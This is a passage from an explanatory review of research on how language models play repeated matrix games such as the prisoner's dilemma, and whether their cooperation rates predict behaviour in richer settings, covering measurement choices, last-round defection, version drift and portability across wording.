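# Do Language Models' Choices in Matrix Games Predict Cooperation in Richer Settings?

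## Matrix games, model agents and what it means to predict

In a matrix game, each player has a few fixed actions and the payoffs fit in a table. Social scientists have used such games since the 1950s to study when people cooperate. In recent years, computer scientists have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games. They usually measure the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a model picks the cooperative action. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) measured this rate for 25 models, found very large differences, and concluded that such differences "determine the cooperative outcomes of every economic interaction these models mediate". However, one of the paper's limitations is that nobody has yet tested whether the behavior carries over to natural-language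 dealings with real money at stake.

The strong conclusion therefore depends on an unresolved inference from a source game to a target setting. The source game is the simple game in which researchers measure a model's behavior, and the target setting is the richer situation whose outcome they want to forecast. A score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts behavior in the target setting. Judging it requires knowing what the games are, how a model is set up to play them, and what would count as a successful forecast.

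### The prisoner's dilemma

The most common source game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran an early version in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which helps the other, or confess, which helps only the one who confesses. Staying silent is called "cooperating" and confessing is called "defecting".

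Four numbers define the game. T is the temptation payoff, for defecting while the other player cooperates. R is the reward each player gets if both cooperate, P the punishment each gets if both defect, and S the "sucker's payoff", for cooperating while the other defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Most recent studies of language models use 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
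|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell goes to Row, the second to Column.

In a single round, if Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row does better by defecting in either case, so defection dominates, and Row doesn't need to guess what Column will do. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is a Pareto optimum, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. The game is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates.

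In a repeated game, a player can reward or punish what the other did before. But if both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds, an argument called backward induction seems to undo this effect. Nothing follows round ten, so both players defect there, as they would in a one-round game. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so they gain nothing by cooperating and defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Two players who follow it earn 10 points each over the whole game, while two who cooperate throughout earn 30 each.

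In practice, people treat a long game of known length much like one of unknown length, except in the last few rounds. Theorists have also long disputed the assumptions behind the backward-induction argument. It requires each player to be certain of the other's reasoning, and to expect defection in the next round even from a partner who has just cooperated nine times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues that if a rational player thinks the other might be playing tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's previous move), there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end. So if a language model cooperates in round four of ten, that does not show that it cannot reason backwards. Its choice in round ten is more informative, because cooperating then can bring no later benefit from the same partner.

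Now let the game have no known end. After each round there is a probability p that another follows. Suppose Column plays grim trigger: cooperate until Row defects once, then defect forever. If Row always cooperates, Row gets 3 per round, and since the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − p), the expected total is 3/(1 − p). If Row defects now, Row gets 5 this round and can get at most 1 in every round after it, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when

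3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − p) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p must be at least 0.5. In general the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), which is 2/4 for these payoffs. Column's threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting forever, neither gains by stopping alone.

Actual experiments use a chance of another round above this threshold, sometimes far above it. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses 70%, at which steady cooperation with a grim-trigger partner is worth 10 points and immediate defection about 7.3. *The Memory Curse* (2026) uses 99%, at which, with the payoffs above, cooperation would be worth 300 points and defection 104.

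Above the threshold, cooperation is possible in equilibrium, but permanent defection by both players remains an equilibrium at every value of p. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers with 2,415 human subjects. By the seventh repeated game that subjects played, 49% cooperated in the opening round when an equilibrium could support cooperation, compared with 14% when none could. One reason many subjects defected even when cooperation was possible in equilibrium is doubt about the partner. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or permanent defection needs a higher p before cooperation becomes the better choice. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that higher threshold is 0.6.

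### Three other games

Battle of the Sexes is a coordination game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In Affonso's version, if both choose A, one player gets 10 and the other gets 7. If both choose B, the amounts are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Neither player is tempted to betray the other. Over many rounds, people commonly settle on taking turns, so a player can do badly by being stubborn or failing to spot the pattern.

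The stag hunt tests trust. Two hunters who hunt stag together get 4 each. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the partner who hunts hare gets 3. If both hunt hare, they get 2 each. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, because a hunter whose partner hunts stag would drop from 4 to 3 by switching to hare. But hare is the safer choice. Against a partner who decides by coin flip, hare yields 2.5 on average and stag yields 2.

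In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot. Suppose four players hold 10 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays half a token to each of the four. A contributed token returns 2 tokens to the group but only 0.5 to the player who gave it. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 20. If only one player contributes nothing, that player ends with 25, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 10. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for groups, and of these games it most resembles the shared resources and joint projects in richer simulations.

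### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and produces text, and by itself it retains nothing between calls, so the prompt has to contain everything it needs to know about the game. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure that later studies have largely kept. They described the payoff table in plain sentences, added the history of the rounds so far, and asked for a choice. They prompted the two models separately, so that neither saw the other's move in advance, then added both choices and scores to the history for the next prompt. Each game lasted ten rounds. They had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long superseded, play 1,224 games this way.

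They also called the two options F and J. Words such as "cooperate" and "defect" carry moral associations from a model's training text, and the model may respond to the word as much as to the payoff. Affonso drew one of six neutral letter pairs for each trial and shuffled the order of the two options each round, in case a model favors a certain letter or whichever option comes first.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature governs how the software picks among them. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable, while at temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. This can change the measured cooperation rate. If two models answer with a single letter, and one puts 55% on cooperating and the other 95%, both cooperate every time at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 they cooperate about 55%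 and 95% of the time. Akata and colleagues used 0, Affonso used 1, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a study of how small design choices alter such experiments, used 0.3. This difference alone means that rates from different studies are not strictly comparable.

Because of this randomness, researchers repeat each game, but the number of runs varies. *The Butterfly Effect* has 30 runs per condition. Affonso ran five trials for each pairing of 16 mostly cheaper models, but only one per opponent and game for the nine most capable models. Affonso says the single trials limit the precision of the individual estimates.

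Studies also differ in whom the model plays. In self-play it plays a copy of itself, in cross-play it plays a different model, and in a third design it plays a fixed opponent, a short program that follows a rule such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger or permanent defection. Fixed opponents let researchers test every model against exactly the same partner. A model's cooperation rate can depend heavily on its opponent, even when its strategy stays the same. Over ten rounds, a model that plays perfect tit-for-tat cooperates 100% of the time against a copy of itself and 10% of the time against a permanent defector. An average over many opponents therefore depends on which opponents the researcher included.

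Scoring rules can also affect measured cooperation. If the software still cannot read an answer after one retry, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) counts it as defection. This keeps failed games in the data, but it makes a model that is merely bad at following the answer format look uncooperative.

A model's reported cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma is its rate under one particular prompt, and not every study uses a neutral one. Some depart from neutrality on purpose. The instructions in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) call the model a "rational agent", name the prisoner's dilemma, and state that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium. The paper treats the statement about the equilibrium as a confound, since a model may defect because of it. *Modeling Human Behavior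 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) has models choose between blue and yellow and never names the game, but its prompt tells them to choose only to maximize their own points. This also steers the models, though toward a goal rather than a particular move.

In most of this work the player is a bare model with a script, but the agents that companies deploy have more parts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that builds prompts, stores information, calls tools and keeps the model working through a task. According to the textbook, game studies have typically used models without tools or added reasoning steps. The system tested can therefore differ from the one deployed even when the situation is the same.

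### What "predicts" can mean

The claim that a game score predicts behavior elsewhere can mean three things. It can mean that cooperation levels are similar, so a model that cooperates 70% of the time in the source game will cooperate about 70% of the time in the target setting. It can mean that rankings match, so the models that cooperate most in the source game will also cooperate most in the target setting. Or it can mean that changes have effects in the same direction, so if a longer memory or higher stakes reduce cooperation in the source game, they will also reduce it in the target setting.

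These can come apart. The figures below are invented.

| Model (invented) | Source game | Target setting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 35% |
| B | 50% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 5% |

The models rank in the same order in both settings, but their cooperation rates are very different. Someone who expected model A to cooperate 80% of the time in the target would be badly wrong. If A, B and C had instead cooperated 20%, 50% and 80% of the time in the target, the average would have matched the source game's exactly, but the ranking would have been reversed. Neither column shows how the models would react if, say, the experimenter let them exchange messages. Measuring that requires running each setting both with and without messages.

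Two estimates of cooperation among people differ in level but rise by similar amounts as another round becomes more likely. In a 1978 study by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, opening-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36% as the chance of another round went from about 0.1 to 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette's statistical model, fitted to later experiments, implies a rise from 49% to 62% for the same payoffs and subjects new to the game. The increases are 17 and about 13 percentage points, although the starting points are 30 points apart, perhaps because the 1978 subjects faced computerized opponents and competed for a single prize.

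Economists have argued over which of these claims a laboratory experiment has to support. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) argue in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that for most studies only the direction of an effect needs to carry over, because laboratory experiments are meant to find general principles of behavior, not to estimate quantities. That is a reasonable standard for an experiment on whether longer memory makes models less cooperative. It is less useful to a company that needs the ranking to hold because it picks a model for a negotiation task by its cooperation score. It is no use to an operator who needs the level, such as how often a group of agents will exhaust a shared budget.

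A correct ranking is the easiest of the three to get by luck. Three models can be ranked in six orders, so a score with no predictive validity has a one in six chance of ranking them correctly. With five models, the chance falls to one in 120. Models from the same developer may also resemble each other, in which case ten models from three model families (the models each developer releases under one name, such as Claude or Gemini) provide less evidence than ten unrelated models would.

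All three claims concern a single number, which can hide the feature that matters in the target. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth has a cooperation rate of 90%, and so does a player who defects in one round out of ten at random. In a deal that happens only once, the first may defect for certain while the second still cooperates nine times in ten. Affonso warns that similar overall rates can go with quite different behavior in the final round.

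### What changes between source and target

A target setting may differ from the source game in its wording, stakes, number of players, available actions and length, as well as in what the players remember and how much skill they need to do well. Some of these differences change the incentives, so a sensible player should behave differently. If behavior changes when the incentives have not, that is evidence against the idea that the source game measured a stable disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way rather than an ability to do so.

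Wording is the clearest case of the second sort. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version of the dilemma with payoffs in prison years and a variant that swaps the labels "cooperate" and "defect", so that "defect" names the action that helps the other player. A model that attends to consequences should choose the action with the same payoffs under either labeling. Researchers use "portability" to mean the extent to which a pattern of choices stays the same when a game is described differently but its payoffs are unchanged, and they have defined a formal measure of it.

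Stakes are harder to classify. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand changes neither the order T > R > P > S nor the threshold of 0.5, yet a person might well play differently for a thousand times as much. For a language model, the points in a prompt are only text at either scale. Changing one payoff alone can change the threshold. Affonso's "harsh" version of the dilemma raises the temptation from 5 to 7, which would raise the threshold from 0.5 to two thirds in an open-ended game.

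Memory and game length both affect whether punishment can work. The prompts in *The Memory Curse* include only a limited number of recent rounds, and a model that sees the last five cannot punish a defection from six rounds ago. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma* compares 100 rounds against one opponent with 100 rounds against changing opponents, whose past behavior the model is not shown. A deployed assistant may have a complete log of past dealings, a partial one, or none, and it will seldom know which dealing is the last.

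Adding agents also weakens punishment. In a two-player game, a player who retaliates by defecting targets only the player who defected, but in the four-player public goods game, withholding a contribution to punish one holdout also hurts the two players who contributed.

Richer settings usually offer more actions than matrix games do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats two moves, simultaneous choice and a single round as idealizations, and notes that relaxing any of them may allow players to cooperate. In its example, a lakeside owner can choose how much fertilizer to use each month after seeing what the neighbors did and how the lake responded. An agent that can send messages can also make promises or lie. In such settings, it may not be obvious which actions are cooperative, and researchers have to decide that before they can predict a cooperation rate.

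The skill a game requires is the difference most likely to mislead. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model disposed to cooperate only has to name the right letter. Affonso's set of games also includes a commons dilemma, in which each player can take up to 50 units from a resource of 100, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. Two players do well if they take 35 each but get nothing if they take 36 each, and the cause could be greed or poor arithmetic. A model with a high score in the source game might therefore fail here even though its disposition hasn't changed, while a selfish but careful model might succeed.

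In most target settings, several of these features change at once, so a failed forecast alone can't show which difference was responsible. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by changing one feature at a time and keeping the payoffs fixed. A few studies, including one of teams of models doing scientific work, instead let many features differ at once and test directly whether the game score predicts what happens in the target setting.

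## How language models play repeated two-player games

### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

In 2023, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first round. Tit-for-tat would have defected only in round two and then gone back to cooperating. The result stayed the same when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, or turned the points into dollars or coins.

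This pattern held under every change of label, which suggests a stable trait, but one sentence in the prompt changed it in one of two follow-up tests. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again in round three. When they instead told it in advance exactly what the other player would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which is the most profitable reply to a partner who will cooperate whatever happens. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always defecting earns 46 points, compared with 29 for tit-for-tat.

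Akata and colleagues also scored the models by the points they earned as a share of the maximum possible. By that standard GPT-4 did well at the prisoner's dilemma because it defected so often, but the same moves would count as a failure in a study that reports cooperation rates.

In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 did badly by either standard. Its partner alternated between the two options, as people often do, but GPT-4 mostly kept choosing the one it preferred. Yet when asked to predict the partner's next move, it was correct from round five onward, and from round three when the prompt presented the game as one between two other players. When the researchers had it predict the partner's move before each choice, it began to alternate in round six. The version of the study published in 2025 added human participants, and van Duijn and colleagues report that people were also more likely to believe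 they were playing another person when the model predicted first. A model can therefore score low on coordination because it doesn't use information it has. An agent whose harness makes it write down predictions before choosing might do much better than its score suggests.

Ten rounds may also be too few for a model to work out what its opponent is doing. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (*Nicer Than Humans*, 2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play games of 100 rounds, 100 times each, against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They also quizzed the models on the rules and the history of play to distinguish odd choices from misread prompts.

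Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with every opponent that ever defected, and nearly always with one that never did. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated 40% of the time or less, but its cooperation rose steeply once the opponent's rate passed about 60%. GPT-3.5 responded least to its opponent's behavior. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with opponents that mostly defected, and it sometimes defected even against one that always cooperated. Llama 2's choices also depended on how much of the game's history the prompt included. Against an opponent that always defected, it kept defecting if it saw only the last ten rounds, but with the full history it gradually returned to cooperating, and it cooperated in every round after round 50.

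Fontana and colleagues conclude that these models are at least as cooperative as typical human players. The comparison is loose, because the human figures come from earlier experiments in which people played each other. Rewards and punishments can't influence an opponent that chooses at random, so always defecting earns the most, however likely that opponent is to cooperate. Llama 2's generosity lowered its score, and we can infer little from it about how Llama 2 would treat a partner that responds to its choices.

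### A battery of 38 games

These studies covered a few models each. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including social dilemmas, auctions and bargaining, and collected 826,990 decisions. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, which were the most capable, played only the fixed strategies.

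Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores in the coordination games varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85. Affonso compares the spreads using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for games of strategic depth, such as guessing two thirds of the group's average guess. The 25 published cooperation rates give a coefficient of about 0.5. These coefficients describe the contrast better than the paper's headline 48-fold difference, which is so large mainly because GPT-5 Nano's rate is close to zero.

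The cooperation rate in this study pools ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, the commons dilemma, a dinner where everyone splits the bill, and the El Farol bar problem, in which going to the bar pays off only if fewer than 60% of the players go. It isn't obvious what cooperating means in the El Farol problem. Claude Opus 4.6's 71.5% is its rate across all ten games, although one of the paper's figures labels it as the rate in the prisoner's dilemma.

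If the score reflects a general disposition, it should at least be consistent with how a model behaves in the battery's other games. In trust games it often is. One player sends money, the amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return. GPT-5 Nano has the lowest trust index, at 0.03, and Claude Opus 4.5 the highest, at 0.66. But Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperates only 19.9% of the time, has a trust index of 0.59, slightly above the average for the Claude models. The connection seems to disappear in bargaining, where Affonso finds that models demand between 32% and 51% of the total regardless of how much they cooperate.

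### Reactions to the other player

An average also doesn't show when a model cooperates. Affonso therefore calculated how often each model cooperated right after its opponent cooperated and right after its opponent defected. The table gives these rates for seven models, along with their cooperation in three of the ten rounds.

| Model | Average | After cooperation | After defection | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
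|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
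| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 plays something close to tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano hardly reacts to its opponent. Llama 3.3 70B behaves most strangely. It cooperated in 14.3% of rounds after the opponent cooperated and in 22.2% after the opponent defected, so an opponent could exploit it by defecting. Affonso could not determine whether this pattern comes from the model's training.

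A model's cooperation rate also depends on its opponents. About 72% of Claude Opus 4.6's rounds after the first followed a cooperative move by its opponent. Weighting its two reaction rates by that share gives a cooperation rate of about 68% for those nine rounds. Including the first round, in which it always cooperated, raises the rate to about 71.6%, almost exactly the published figure. Claude Haiku 4.5, which also played against other language models, faced opponents that cooperated only half the time. A player with Opus 4.6's reaction rates would have cooperated about 54% of the time against that mix.

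Affonso suggests that cooperation rises with a model's capacity. The two Haiku models average about 40%, some 30 points below the larger Claude models, but by the calculation above, as much as half of that gap could come from the different opponents. The true share is probably smaller, since a more cooperative player also draws more cooperation from opponents that reciprocate.

Affonso uses the reaction rates to sort models into types, but the data can't support the distinction between two of them. Most of the Claude models are labeled "strict reciprocators", close to tit-for-tat, and the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", close to grim trigger, because they cooperate after fewer than 3% of defections. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect immediately after a defection, so a perfect player of either would score zero on this measure. The two strategies differ only once the opponent has returned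 to cooperating, which is what Akata and colleagues tested with their program that defected once. Gemini 3 Pro's lower rate of cooperation after cooperation might reflect lasting punishment, but some of it comes from the last round. A player who reciprocated perfectly through round nine and always defected in the last round would score about 89% with a fully cooperative partner.

### What happens when punishment ends

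The prompts told every model that the game would last ten rounds. Earlier studies that Affonso cites found that people still cooperate in about 10% to 20% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of its 61 games in round nine and in none of them in round ten. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell almost as much. Claude Opus 4.6's rate barely changed, ending at 56.9%. Claude rarely cooperates just after an opponent defects, so in round ten it probably cooperated with most of the opponents that were still cooperating in round nine and with almost none of the others.

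Only the last round distinguishes models that cooperate for later gain from models that would cooperate anyway, and it makes up just a tenth of the average cooperation rate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about 62% of the time over the first nine rounds, and its sharp drop in the tenth lowered its overall average by only six points.

Models with similar average scores can behave very differently in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by less than two points overall, well within the margin of error, but in the last round Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32.2% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 58.9%. If these habits carried over to business, the two models might treat a regular supplier alike until the final order, when the supplier could no longer respond to a broken promise.

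Affonso reads the Claude pattern as cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that the models may not be inclined to use backward induction. That caveat matters less for round ten, where recognizing that defection dominates requires no reasoning about later rounds. A shared history may also contribute to the cooperation, since recent models tend to defect in one-shot dilemmas on the CoopEval benchmark.

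A drop in cooperation in the last round doesn't prove that a model is calculating, either. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested smaller open-weight models. Three of ten defected in the last round even in a version of the game that gave them no reason to. They may have been reproducing a pattern from texts about the prisoner's dilemma.

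### From one model version to the next

Cooperation among OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. The smaller GPT-5 Nano cooperated even less, at 1.5%. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. All of these models belonged to the group of 16 that played each other, so a change of experimental design cannot explain the shifts.

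These trends do not reliably predict how the next release will behave. Google's cooperation rate had been rising, but it fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate for OpenAI's larger models had been falling, but it rose from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. These four models played each fixed strategy only once per game, and the margins of error are wide (roughly 26% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro), but the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap within either pair.

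Affonso warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would find that the new model defects 33 times as often, but the paper's own table implies a rise in defection from about 50% to 94%. Even that smaller increase would make a forecast based on the old model badly wrong. Old measurements can be unreliable even when the average stays stable, as with the Sonnet models. Forecasting a successor's behavior therefore requires measuring that successor, including how it plays in the last round.

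A model's developer is only a limited guide to how much it cooperates. Affonso calls the developer the strongest predictor of cooperation, but four of the seven developers have only one or two models in the sample, and the paper reports no formal test because there are too few models per developer. Anthropic's four larger models fit the claim, all falling between 69.0% and 71.5%. But OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5% to 53.7%, and Google's six vary almost as much.

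Developers' reputations for cooperation can also change quickly. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes evolutionary tournaments, in which players that score well take up a growing share of the population. Gemini models cooperated less as the chance of another round fell. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, and the basic one's share of the population shrank when each round had a 25% chance of being the last. Less than a year later, OpenAI's small GPT-5 models were the least cooperative in Affonso's sample, although the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

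*Not a Monolith* (2026) also used evolutionary tournaments, with strategies from the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. Much as with Western models, cooperative strategies took the largest share when the starting population was balanced and no moves were altered by chance. The four models otherwise behaved differently, and the paper concludes that each lab sets the behavior of its own models. However, the study included only one model per lab, so it can't separate differences between labs from differences between individual models.

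The battery mostly measures behavior under a single bare style of prompt, because Affonso registered versions of the games with cover stories, stated goals and personality prompts but did not run them at scale. There also appears to be no comparable battery for models released since mid-2026. Given the shifts between earlier model versions, the existing scores are a poor basis for guessing how those models play.

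### Tournaments against classical strategies

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a prisoner's dilemma tournament, which tit-for-tat won. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a similar contest against 240 strategies, including the original entries and later ones. Games lasted either 50 rounds or an unknown number, with a 5% chance of ending after each round, and the researchers repeated every pairing 20 times. The models did as well as or better than the best classical strategies. They usually settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative programs and switched to defecting against hostile ones.

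This shows that language models can earn a lot of points in a long game, but not that they are cooperative. A player does well in a tournament by cooperating with programs that reciprocate and exploiting those that never retaliate, so the best approach depends on which programs enter. Singh and colleagues also emphasize the number of wins, which is an odd measure for this game because tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, yet it won Axelrod's tournament on total points. The prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and used the words "cooperate" and "defect", so the models could draw on what they had learned about the game in training.

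The researchers then had ten people play against an opponent that changed strategy partway through. They report in their introduction that the models adapted more slowly than the people, but in their table the best model adapted in 3.7 rounds and the people in 5.4. They also conclude that people cooperated more in the long run, but in the table the model cooperated more, at 66.8% against 62.3%. Because there were only ten participants and the text contradicts the table, it is best not to rely on this comparison.

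### Comparisons with human players

In a larger study from 2026, Bin Tareaf had 12 open-weight models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Average cooperation in experiments with people usually lies between 20% and 50%, but ten of the models cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%. Only three models cooperated less as the rounds went on, as people typically do. A simple learning program that repeats choices that earned good payoffs before came closer to human behavior than any of the language models, cooperating 42% of the time.

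Models of the same family and similar size did not always play alike. Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of the dilemma, while the smaller Qwen3-4B never cooperated. In a four-player public goods game, both models contributed everything they had throughout. Qwen3-32B cooperated 95% of the time in the dilemma but contributed only 15% of its points in the first round of the public goods game and nothing in the last. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, a forecast from one game to the other would have been badly wrong, even though both games are simpler than a realistic setting.

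People's cooperation rates also depend on the setting. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* draws on an experiment in which people played 100 rounds. They cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing, which makes sense because there is less to gain from building trust with someone who is about to leave. Of the five small models in the study, Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Qwen 2.5 and Phi therefore failed to match even the direction of the human effect, the least demanding of the three kinds of prediction. However, the study is small, and its two conditions also differed in the opponent's memory, since the model's opponent had none when partners changed.

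LLM agents can also match the average human cooperation rate while behaving very differently from people as individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) tested nine open-weight models in a network game that human volunteers had already played. Each of 625 players made one choice per round, which applied to all four of their neighbors. The researchers selected the model closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4, so the rough match (29.1% for the model, 36.8% for people) is not surprising. But cooperation rates varied far less among agents than among people, with standard deviations of 6.9 and 17.0 percentage points. The agents also responded differently to their neighbors' previous choices. A forecast based on these agents would probably underestimate how many holdouts a group will contain.

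The most direct comparison is *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), which recruited 234 participants, most of whom played GPT-5.2 for real money. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. With the payoffs used, cooperation can be an equilibrium once that chance reaches 35%. Among the 54 people who could not chat with the model, between 50% and 65% cooperated in the first round of each game, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first and mostly played like tit-for-tat, but it punished defections for longer than people did. Its long punishments resemble those of GPT-4 in 2023.

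GPT-5.2's friendly openings differ greatly from the 2.4% for GPT-5 Nano in Affonso's games. The difference may be partly due to the models, but the games also differed. Affonso's games had a known last round, which gives a player who reasons backwards a reason to defect from the start. Anwar and Georgalos's games had no known end, and their payoffs favored cooperation. A single model that followed its incentives could therefore have produced both results.

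Other cues can change how a model plays even when the incentives stay the same. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) used 20-round games in which Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o saw a picture of their partner's face. The models cooperated 54.6% of the time when the face showed a positive emotion and 43.6% when it showed a negative one.

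## The same game with different wording, stakes or memory

A game's payoffs stay the same if the prompt includes a picture of the partner's face, tells a new cover story, uses a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, or is written in French. A deployed agent will almost never meet a game in the researcher's exact words, so any forecast based on a cooperation rate assumes that the rate would stay the same after such changes. Changing the stakes or memory alters the incentives in some cases but not in others.

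### Measuring portability

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, split each decision problem into two parts. One part, x, contains everything that affects the payoffs, such as the amounts at stake and the players' roles. The other, z, contains the rest of the presentation, such as whether the other player is called "Employee 47" or "Player A". A model's behavior is portable if its choices depend only on x. A portable model can still cooperate in one game and defect in another, but it treats two descriptions of the same game alike.

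They studied seven one-shot games. Four involve sharing or trust: the public goods game, the trust game, the dictator game (one player divides a sum and the other has no say) and the ultimatum game (the other player can reject the division, leaving both with nothing). The other three are two-by-two matrix games, a guessing game and choices between lotteries. For each game they wrote 40 descriptions, which had the same rules and stated the payoffs in the same way but told different stories. They then drew payoffs at random and recorded each model's choices many times under every description.

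Next they fitted a linear regression, a simple formula that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs, to choices made under several source descriptions. They fitted a second formula to choices made under another description, the target, then used both to predict target choices they had set aside. If a model is portable, the two formulas should give matching predictions.

Dong and colleagues measure disagreement by total variation distance. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

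TV = ½ Σ |P − Q|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Here each outcome pairs what a formula predicted with what the model then chose. In the invented example below, a model makes ten choices under the target description, five of them cooperative. Each formula has labeled every choice as likely or unlikely to be cooperative.

| Prediction and choice (invented) | Formula from other descriptions | Formula from the target | Difference |
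|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, cooperated | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Likely, defected | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unlikely, cooperated | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unlikely, defected | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

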